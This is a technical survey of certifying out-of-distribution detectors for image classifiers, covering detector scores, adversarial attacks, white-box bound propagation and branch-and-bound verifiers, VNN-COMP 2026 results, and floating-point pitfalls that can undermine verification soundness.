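# Certifying out-of-distribution detectors: black-box methods compared with white-box neural network verification

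## What a certificate for an out-of-distribution detector says

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to every picture, even a picture of something that was not in its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a rule that runs beside the classifier and flags inputs unlike the training data, so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). People want OOD detectors for medical diagnosis and driving, where a confident wrong answer can cause harm. But detectors also make mistakes. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice, or an ordinary change such as a slight rotation, can switch a detector's decision.

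A certificate guarantees that the detector's decision stays the same for every changed version of an input within a given set, called the perturbation set. Programs called verifiers produce certificates. White-box verifiers use the network's layers and weights to compute bounds on its output. Black-box verifiers use only the outputs for inputs they choose, so they need an assumption about how the output behaves between those inputs.

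### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors in this literature compute a single number $S(x)$ from an image $x$ and compare it with a threshold $\tau$. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) treats a high score as in-distribution (ID), so the detector accepts $x$ if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it as OOD if $S(x) < \tau$. Other papers reverse the sign, which makes no substantive difference. Engineers choose the threshold using held-out ID images. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) sets it so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of these images even when they are unaltered.

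Post-hoc detectors compute the score from an already trained classifier. The classifier turns the image into a feature vector $h(x)$, and its last linear layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities $p_k(x) = e^{z_k(x)} / \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$.

The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its favourite class:

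$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

The energy score uses all the logits:

$$E(x;T) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)/T}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x;T).$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, which many papers set to 1. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities but raises $S_{\text{energy}}$ by that constant, so the energy score keeps information about the overall size of the logits that MSP loses.

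The Mahalanobis score works on the features. A Gaussian distribution fitted to each class has a mean $\mu_k$, and all classes share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score is the negative squared distance from the input's features to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the spread of the data:

$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = -\min_k \,(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_k).$$

A white-box verifier has to bound this last formula as well as the underlying network. A black-box verifier works the same way whatever the formula is, as long as it can read the final number.

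### The two properties

Write $B(x)$ for the perturbation set around $x$, which includes $x$ itself. A detector can fail in two directions, so there are two properties to certify. For an ID input, no changed version may be rejected:

$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} S(x') \ge \tau \qquad \text{(ID property)}.$$

For an OOD input, no changed version may slip through:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} S(x') < \tau \qquad \text{(OOD property)}.$$

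Attackers solve the same two problems. Stoica and colleagues attack ID images by minimising the score and OOD images by maximising it. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) verifies a version of the OOD property for MSP. It computes an upper bound on the largest softmax probability that any label can reach when noise perturbs an OOD input.

With MSP, the two properties differ in difficulty. The OOD property splits into $K$ separate problems, since the largest probability stays below $\tau$ exactly when every class probability does. The ID property concerns the minimum of a maximum, which does not split this way. A verifier can instead show that the probability of the predicted class never drops below $\tau$. This is always sufficient. It is also necessary when $\tau$ exceeds one half and the perturbation set is connected, because two classes cannot both have a probability above one half, so the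 class above $\tau$ cannot change within the set.

A detector can trivially satisfy the ID property for every image by accepting everything, or the OOD property by rejecting everything. Satisfying both is sometimes impossible. If the perturbation set allows an ID image and an OOD image to be changed into the same image, no detector can satisfy both properties for that pair, because the shared image's score would have to lie on both sides of the threshold. A larger perturbation set makes such overlaps more likely.

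Most verification research concerns the classifier's label. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), formulates that problem as finding the minimum, over the perturbation set, of the true class's logit minus another class's logit. If the minimum is positive for every other class, the label cannot change. A certificate for a detector uses the score minus the threshold instead of the difference of logits. Neither certificate implies the other. In a ten-class problem, for example, the top class can remain "cat" while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.4, and a detector that thresholds this probability at 0.7 would then reject the image.

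### Pixel balls and transformations

One common perturbation set is a ball in pixel space. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it contains every image within distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$B_{p,\epsilon}(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The norm defines how distance is measured. Under $\ell_\infty$, the most common choice in the studies below, each pixel value may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. Under $\ell_2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most $\epsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the ball around it has 3,072 dimensions.

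The other common set comes from a transformation $T_\theta$ with one or a few parameters:

$$B(x) = \{T_\theta(x) : \theta \in \Theta\}.$$

For rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, $\theta$ is a single angle, so the set is a curve in the same 3,072-dimensional space.

Only some transformations keep an image inside a small pixel ball. Brightening every pixel by at most 8/255 keeps the image inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of that radius, so a certificate for the ball covers this change. Rotating the image by a few degrees moves edges, and a pixel beside a sharp edge may change from black to white, which puts the image far outside any ball that researchers normally certify. The ball also contains many noise patterns that no rotation produces.

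The number of dimensions also determines how thoroughly queries can cover the inputs. Twenty-one queries cover the rotations from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of one degree. Trying every combination of just the lowest and highest permitted pixel values in the CIFAR-10 ball takes $2^{3072}$ queries, a number with 925 digits. Unsurprisingly, Vood, the black-box verifier for OOD detectors from Zhang et al., in *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations*, deals with natural transformations.

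A verifier cannot correct a badly chosen perturbation set, so someone still has to judge whether every image in the set should get the same decision. Gursoy and Mansard, whose detector compares an image with a mirrored and a cropped copy, warn that these changes, though usually harmless for natural photographs, can alter the meaning of digits, readable text or classes that depend on orientation. On clean ImageNet photographs, their four classifiers kept the same prediction under mirroring or a 90% crop for 86% to 97% of images.

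### Access, soundness and completeness

The terms white-box and black-box also describe attackers, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, while a black-box attacker can only query the network. A black-box verifier also reaches its conclusion only by querying the network, but its certificate, if correct, holds against every attacker, including one who knows all the weights.

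A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. For the ID property, let $m$ be the true minimum of the score over the perturbation set. A sound verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound $L \le m$ and certifies the input when $L \ge \tau$. If $L < \tau$, the detector may actually fail on some perturbed input, or the bound may just be loose. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines which is the case.

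Li and colleagues report that complete verification of networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero) is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete one would certify. The survey also separates deterministic verifiers from probabilistic ones, which may wrongly certify a non-robust input, but only with a small probability fixed in advance.

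Without any assumptions, a method that only queries the detector cannot be sound over a continuous perturbation set, because the score could fall below the threshold between the points it tests, however many there are.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts near the original image. At each step it uses the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that should push the score toward the threshold, then moves the image back into the permitted ball if it has left. It stops after 10, 40 or 100 steps. If the score has crossed the threshold, the image is a counterexample and the property is false. Otherwise the property remains unproven, because the attack has scored only a few dozen of the many images in the ball.

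Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the lowest score that an attack finds is 0.74. The true minimum is then at most 0.74, but it could be 0.73 or 0.40. A verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on that minimum. A bound of 0.71 would prove that the minimum is above the threshold, but a bound of 0.55 would not be enough to determine whether it is.

Changing only the target of an attack can change how strong a detector looks. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retested a defence called OSAD, whose designers had attacked only the classifier. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random ID image and a random OOD image in the right order; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. OSAD scored 0.813 when they attacked the classifier and 0.544 when they attacked the detector itself.

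Their main experiment applied PGD at radius 8/255 to detectors for CIFAR-10, with eight other image collections as OOD data. The detectors without special training did much worse under attack. MSP on a vision transformer fell from an AUROC of 0.975 to 0.448 when only ID images were attacked, to 0.172 when only OOD images were, and to 0.002 when both were. The Mahalanobis score on the same network fell from 0.995 to 0.000 when both were attacked. ATD, a detector that the team trained on attacked ID and OOD images, kept an AUROC of 0.693 in the same setting. This was the best result in their comparison, but it was measured against only one attack, and a stronger one could lower it.

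Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors flag adversarial images. They attacked the classifier with four methods and counted the altered test images as OOD. For PGD at radius 4/255 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes), the detectors SCALE, GEN, ASH and DICE all had an AUROC of about 0.002 or less, which means that the attacked images almost always scored as more in-distribution than the clean ones. Only two detectors, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, showed even partial success. These results need careful reading as evidence about certificates, because the ID property requires a detector to accept a slightly altered ID image, whereas this test rewards it for rejecting one. A detector with a perfect record of ID certificates would therefore do badly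 on this test.

The newer tests have not brought better news for the standard scores. Stoica and colleagues ran 40-step PGD attacks directly on the scores of CIFAR-10 detectors, averaging over six OOD collections. Their results for MSP and energy, as AUROC:

| Pixel radius | MSP, ID images attacked | MSP, OOD images attacked | Energy, ID images attacked | Energy, OOD images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
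| 2/255 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.723 | 0.552 |
| 4/255 | 0.487 | 0.251 | 0.512 | 0.229 |
| 8/255 | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.208 | 0.032 |

Their own method, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of the image and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Its best variant kept about 0.59 in both directions at 8/255, which is far above the table's last row but not far above guessing. The attack followed the gradient of the underlying score, not of ROSS. An attack aimed at ROSS itself did less damage, which is encouraging but, for the reason above, not a guarantee.

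The clearest warning comes from Gursoy and Mansard's tests of their own detector, TriScore, which combines three signals. In October 2026 they compared it with 15 other post-hoc detectors on four ImageNet classifiers under ten attacks on the classifier. TriScore had the best mean AUROC on every classifier, between 0.62 and 0.72. They then ran a 40-step attack that also had access to the detector. On the Swin-T classifier, the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected rose from 16.3% to 99.3%. On all four classifiers, the best attack with access to the detector succeeded for at least 86% of images.

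### What a certificate leaves out

Neither property rules out the attack in that last experiment. The attacked photographs came from ImageNet, so they were ID images. The detector accepted them, as the ID property requires, but the classifier mislabeled them. Protection from this attack also requires a certificate for the classifier's answer.

A certified decision can also be wrong. During development, an engineer knows which test images are ID and which are OOD, and can check the matching property, which requires the detector to be right about the original image. In use, nobody knows which images are OOD, so a verifier can establish only that the decision is stable, and an OOD image that receives a high score may keep it throughout the perturbation set. Franco (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, raises the possibility that an OOD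 image missed by standard detectors could still pass certification. If OOD images passed more often than ID images, certification would be an unsafe guide to which predictions to trust.

The structure of the classifier gives a reason to expect some stable mistakes from the energy score. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classifier's last layer, which computes the logits as $W^{\top}h(x)$. Suppose an OOD input $v$ has features $h(v) = h(x) + \delta$, where $x$ is some ID input. Its logits are then $W^{\top}h(x) + W^{\top}\delta$. If $\delta$ lies in the null space of $W^{\top}$, the set of vectors that this matrix sends to zero, the last term vanishes. Then $v$ and $x$ have the same logits and therefore the same energy, however far apart their features are. The null space contains nonzero vectors whenever there are more features than classes. With 512 features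 and ten classes, it has at least 502 dimensions.

The same argument applies to MSP, which also depends only on the logits. The Mahalanobis score is computed directly from the features, so it can differ between inputs with the same logits. A milder version of the problem remains outside the null space, because a large change in the features can still change the logits very little if it is in the direction where $W$ has its smallest nonzero singular value.

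The argument shows that the blind spots exist in feature space, but not how many real images fall into them. The remedy from Isaac-Medina and colleagues gives some indication. It shrinks the null space with an extra layer and adds a training penalty that raises the smallest singular value. On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that admits 95% of ID images, it reduced the share of OOD images that the detector accepts from 33.66% to 28.22%. No certificate of stability would have exposed the OOD images that the detector still accepted.

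A certificate for a detector's decision is also different from a certificate of average accuracy under distribution shift, although the two have similar names. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the expected loss of a model when the data come from a new distribution $Q$ instead of the original $P$. Their bound covers every $Q$ within a chosen Hellinger distance,

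$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \int \left(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\right)^2 dz},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two densities. It needs only an upper limit on the loss and the mean and variance of the loss on data from $P$, so it works for any black-box model, and with a finite sample it holds with a stated probability. But it concerns an average. A guarantee of 80% accuracy allows one answer in five to be wrong and does not identify which. Nor does a small Hellinger distance correspond to a small change in pixels. If an attacker shifts every image by an imperceptible amount and none of the results could have come from $P$, the distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible value.

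## How white-box verifiers bound a network's output

A white-box verifier computes a guaranteed bound on the score by tracking the whole perturbation set through the network, layer by layer, and recording which values the neurons could take at each layer. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that choosing how to record these values involves a trade-off, because tighter bounds take more computation.

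A tiny network can illustrate the main methods. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons that both compute $\mathrm{relu}(x) = \max(x, 0)$. Its output $y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$ is always 0, but a verifier has to derive this from the weights.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Suppose the inputs to an affine layer $z = Wx + b$ lie between $l$ and $u$. Write $c = (l+u)/2$ for the midpoints and $r = (u-l)/2$ for the half-widths. Each output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit, which gives

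$$\underline{z} = Wc + b - |W|\,r, \qquad \overline{z} = Wc + b + |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so it maps the interval $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$ to $[\max(\underline{z},0), \max(\overline{z},0)]$. Each layer needs one multiplication by $W$ and one by $|W|$, so IBP costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

In the example, IBP finds that each hidden neuron lies in $[0,1]$. The output could be as low as $0 - 1$ or as high as $1 - 0$, so the bound is $[-1, 1]$. The calculation allows the first neuron to be 1 while the second is 0, although the two are always equal. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem. Every layer widens the intervals in this way, so the final intervals for a deep network are often too wide to certify anything, unless engineers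 have trained the network to keep them narrow.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) replace the constant limits with linear functions, which preserve some of the dependence between neurons. Affine layers need no approximation, because they are already linear. Nor does a ReLU whose input cannot change sign: if $l \ge 0$ it returns $z$ unchanged, and if $u \le 0$ it returns 0. Researchers call such a neuron stable. For an unstable neuron, with $l < 0 < u$, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

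$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a linear function of the layer before. Repeating the step all the way back produces a linear function of the input, $a^{\top}x + d$, which never exceeds the true output anywhere in the perturbation set. Over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$, its minimum is

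$$a^{\top}x_0 + d - \epsilon \|a\|_1,$$

where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $0.5x + 0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the lower line is $0.5x$. The upper bound on the output is then $(0.5x + 0.5) - 0.5x = 0.5$, and the lower bound is $-0.5$ by the same calculation. The interval $[-0.5, 0.5]$ is half as wide as before because the terms in $x$ cancel.

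The result depends on the slope. For a general $\alpha$, the upper bound in this example is $0.5 + |0.5 - \alpha|$, so a slope of 0 or 1 gives $[-1, 1]$ again and the extra work doesn't tighten the bounds. A common rule picks 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here the area is the same for every $\alpha$, and the rule excludes 0.5, which gives the lowest upper bound. The α-CROWN refinement adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final lower bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the result is sound even if the optimization stops early.

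Working backwards takes far more computation than IBP. The lines for a layer depend on $l$ and $u$ for each of its neurons, so the verifier must bound every hidden neuron as well as the output, and each of those bounds needs its own pass back to the input. For a network with 784 inputs and seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, IBP needs about 1.1 million multiplications, while working backwards from every hidden neuron, once for its lower limit and once for its upper limit, needs about a billion. A graphics processor (GPU) still does this quickly, but the gap widens with depth and width. Verifiers can save time by taking the hidden neurons' limits from IBP, but this makes the lines looser.

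### Branch and bound

No choice of slope makes the bound in the example narrower than $[-0.5, 0.5]$, but splitting the input range at $x = 0$ reduces the combined bound to exactly 0. For $x$ between 0 and 1, both neurons return $x$, so the output is $x - x = 0$. For $x$ between −1 and 0, both return 0, so the output is also 0.

The split works only because the verifier keeps linear functions. IBP, which keeps only intervals, still gives $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$ on the half from 0 to 1. Dividing that half into pieces of width $w$ gives $[-w, w]$ on each piece, so IBP needs 100 pieces on that half alone to show that the output stays within 0.01 of zero.

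Branch and bound repeats this idea until the whole problem is settled. The verifier bounds the output, and if the bound is too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards a part once the bound proves the property there, and stops if it finds a counterexample. Splitting the input range is practical when there are few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions, have only five (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For an image with thousands of pixel values, verifiers usually split on an unstable ReLU instead. The ReLU's input is at least 0 in one part and at most 0 in the other, so the ReLU is linear in each.

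The assumption also rules out some inputs, and β-CROWN uses this to tighten the bound. Suppose the verifier splits only on the first neuron and takes the part where $x \ge 0$. The first neuron then returns exactly $x$, while the second still lies below $0.5x + 0.5$, so the output is at least $x - (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x - 0.5$. Over the full range, this expression has a minimum of −1 at $x = -1$, an input the assumption excludes. β-CROWN subtracts $\beta x$ from the expression, with $\beta \ge 0$. Since $x \ge 0$ in this part, the subtraction can only lower the expression, so the bound stays valid. With $\beta = 0.5$, the expression becomes the constant −0.5, which is half as far from the true minimum as −1. The verifier finds good values of $\beta$ by gradient ascent, as it does for $\alpha$.

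Once a part has no unstable ReLUs, the network is linear there, and a linear program can check it exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but $k$ unstable neurons can produce $2^k$ parts. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and $2^{300}$ is about $10^{90}$. The method is usable only because good bounds let the verifier discard most parts long before it has split on every neuron.

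### What NP-completeness implies

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete because such networks can encode logic puzzles. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, one of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe, turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks. Such an encoding is short. Let each input $x_i$ range from 0 to 1, and let $s_j$ be the sum of the three terms in clause $j$, with $1 - x_i$ standing for "not $x_i$". Define two outputs:

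$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j \mathrm{relu}(1 - s_j), \qquad y_2 = \sum_i \big[\mathrm{relu}(x_i) - \mathrm{relu}(2x_i - 1)\big].$$

The first output reaches 1 only if every $s_j$ is at least 1. Each term of the second output rises from 0 to one half and falls back to 0, so $y_2 \le 0$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that settled all such networks quickly would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists, since a counterexample may be hard to find but is easy to check. Singh and colleagues note that verification is undecidable for networks of unrestricted type, so no algorithm can settle every case.

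This is a statement about the worst case, and measurements suggest that many networks trained on photographs do not contain such hard problems. Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%, with the share ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network. Kaulen had used certified training, which makes properties easier to prove, so an ordinary classifier would leave a larger share unsettled. At 1,000 seconds each, the unsettled cases alone took more than 800 hours.

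Verification difficulty also depends on how a network represents its function. The tool ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function. In the example with two identical ReLUs, the difficulty also comes from the representation, since the function itself is very simple.

### The leading tools in 2026

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In the latest competition, in July 2026, thirteen tools worked on 3,373 problems in the main track. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks received 100. The table shows the top four tools and two others.

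| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Answers wrong or lacking a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN combines GPU-based linear relaxation, optimised slopes and branch and bound. Its developers also claim every title from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, note. Their recent addition, which gives that work its name, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a subproblem that need no further search. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the team reported that it cut problem size and running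 time by more than half on one class of control problems.

Vibecheck was the surprise of 2026, coming within 3% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It uses much the same techniques as the winner.

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then linear relaxation with optimised slopes, but never branches. It proved 544 properties, 27% of the winner's total. This figure probably understates how much relaxation can prove alone, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove. SobolBox is the only entry that treats the network purely as a black box. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

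### Operations beyond ReLU

Linear relaxation works for any function that a verifier can enclose between two lines over an interval. The library behind α,β-CROWN covers sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and pooling, as well as recurrent networks and transformers. PyRAT also lists softmax. Bright, by contrast, accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs.

Branching was harder to extend beyond ReLU networks. A ReLU is linear on both sides of 0, so it can be split there, but a sigmoid is curved everywhere and has no obvious place to split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* presents GenBaB, a method that computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. It handles sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU, and also the multiplications inside LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and vision transformers. Splitting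 brings the two bounding lines closer to a curved function, but they still don't coincide with it, so the method loses the exactness possible with ReLU networks.

OOD scores use nonlinear operations, namely exponentials, logarithms or squared distances. An engineer can add the score to the network as extra layers. A power-grid benchmark in the competition does the same with constraints that involve squares, sines and cosines, because the old specification language could not express them. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks.

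A tool that accepts transformers may handle only very small ones. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters, and classify around 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They also use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. The convolutional benchmarks include a much larger network, VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, although some of the properties to be verified let only a single pixel change.

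### Does a sound verifier cover the deployed network?

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. The competition's organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so they catch a false proof mainly when another tool produces a counterexample. The last column of the table may therefore be too low. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) works on one remedy, in which the verifier writes out a proof that a separate, reliable program can check. The organisers have a long-term goal of making such proofs compulsory.

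A correct proof may not hold for the deployed network, because the proof assumes exact real arithmetic and computers round. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to $10^{-6}$, the number of answers counted as wrong rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that falls short by up to $10^{-4}$ still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

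The differences between a network's exact real-number output and its computed output are usually tiny, but Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can make them as large as desired. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which means that the bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, which means that they contain every output the deployed network can produce. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, if $\omega = 2^{53}$, then $\omega + 1$ rounds back to $\omega$, so $\omega + 1 - \omega$ gives 0, while $\omega - \omega + 1$ gives 1. Hardware, software libraries and even the number of images processed together can change the order.

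The team planted neurons that compute such sums in a digit classifier trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1. Depending on the result, the network's accuracy is either a normal 98.11% or 0.11%. Of the five networks, one fails at 32-bit precision and another at 64-bit precision. Whether the remaining three fail depends on the order of addition.

The second order-based network shows why a careful verifier can fail. The planted neuron adds 512 copies of $2/512$, then $\omega$, then $-\omega$. Every step in this order is exact, and the sum is 2. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic in the same order obtains $[2,2]$, which is correct for real numbers. But if the computer starts with $\omega$, rounding removes each small term and the sum is 0, which triggers the bad behaviour. The third network replaces the small fractions with 512 ones, and far fewer orders of addition lead a verifier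 to include 0 in its interval.

This also happens in practice. Szász and colleagues ran the order-based networks in eight settings, which were every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. The first network malfunctioned in five of them. With PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of ten. The second malfunctioned in one setting and the third in none.

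They then gave the networks to existing verifiers, with 100 test images. A verifier passed if it never certified an image.

| Verifier | Arithmetic | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 64-bit, CPU | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| MN-BaB | 64-bit, GPU | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| β-CROWN with branching | 32-bit CPU; 64-bit CPU and GPU | failed | passed | failed | failed |
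| GCP-CROWN | 64-bit, CPU | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| DeepPoly | 64-bit, CPU | failed | passed | passed | failed |
| RefinePoly | 64-bit, CPU | failed | passed | passed | failed |
| DeepZ | 64-bit, CPU | failed | passed | passed | failed |
| RefineZono | 64-bit, CPU | failed | passed | passed | failed |

Every verifier failed at least one test, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which are components of α,β-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the passes on the second order-based network to luck, such as the verifier happening to use wider intervals or a different order of addition, because their proofs rule out any general guarantee.

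The paper offers no complete solution. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. Adding the terms in decreasing order does not help either, because it can miss the lowest possible sum. The team suspects that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard. The most promising approach is to keep the deployment environment completely fixed, so that the order of addition, precision and rounding are known, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Bound propagation is then sound for the deployed network too. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, is another possibility.

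How much rounding differences matter for an OOD detector depends on who supplied the network. If the engineers trained it themselves, the differences are likely to be small, and they can require the verified score to clear the threshold by a much larger margin. A margin doesn't protect against a planted neuron, because the attacker chooses how far the output moves. A black-box verifier that queries the deployed system would record the bad behaviour if it occurred during the queries, but could miss it as completely as a white-box verifier if the queries used a different batch size.

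## White-box certificates for out-of-distribution detectors

A neural network verifier that can bound a classifier's logits or features can usually bound an OOD detector's score as well, although the bound is much looser for some scores than for others. Zhang et al. disagree in the abstract of their paper on Vood, where they write that verifiers handle only standard network structures and do not work on OOD detectors, whose structure is non-standard. If they were right, certifying a detector would require relying on queries.

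### From network bounds to score bounds

MSP depends only on differences between logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_k}$ gives

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-(z_k(x) - z_l(x))}}.$$

Suppose a verifier has shown that $z_k(x') - z_l(x') \le U_{kl}$ for every $x'$ in the perturbation set, with $U_{kk} = 0$. Putting $U_{kl}$ in place of each difference makes every term of the sum as small as it can be, so

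$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} S_{\text{MSP}}(x') \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-U_{kl}}}.$$

If the right-hand side is below $\tau$, the OOD property holds. For the ID property, the verifier uses lower bounds on the differences for the predicted class to compute a lower bound on that class's probability.

The verifier should bound each logit difference $z_k - z_l$ directly. Suppose there are two classes and a perturbation moves both logits together, so that $z_1 = 2 + s$ and $z_2 = s$, with $s$ between −1 and 1. The difference is always 2 and $p_1$ is always 0.88. Bounding the logits separately, by $[1,3]$ and $[-1,1]$, would allow a difference of 4 and a probability of 0.98. Merging the subtraction into the last layer avoids this overestimate, because $z_k - z_l$ is an affine function of the features.

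The energy score rises with every logit. If each logit lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$, then

$$T \log \sum_k e^{l_k/T} \;\le\; S_{\text{energy}}(x') \;\le\; T \log \sum_k e^{u_k/T}.$$

Since a shift common to all logits shifts the score equally, this interval is never wider than the widest logit interval. Linear relaxation can do better for the ID property. The score is a convex function of the logits, so its tangent plane at the original logits $z^0$ never lies above it:

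$$S_{\text{energy}}(z) \ge S_{\text{energy}}(z^0) + \sum_k p_k \,(z_k - z_k^0),$$

where $p_k$ are the softmax probabilities at $z^0$, computed with temperature $T$. The right-hand side is a single linear function of the logits, which a verifier can carry back to the input like any other output.

The Mahalanobis score needs squares. Writing $\Sigma^{-1} = A^{\top}A$ turns the squared distance to class $k$ into $\sum_i v_i^2$, where $v = A(h(x) - \mu_k)$ is one more affine layer. If $v_i$ lies between $l$ and $u$, two lines enclose its square:

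$$2cv_i - c^2 \;\le\; v_i^2 \;\le\; (l+u)v_i - lu,$$

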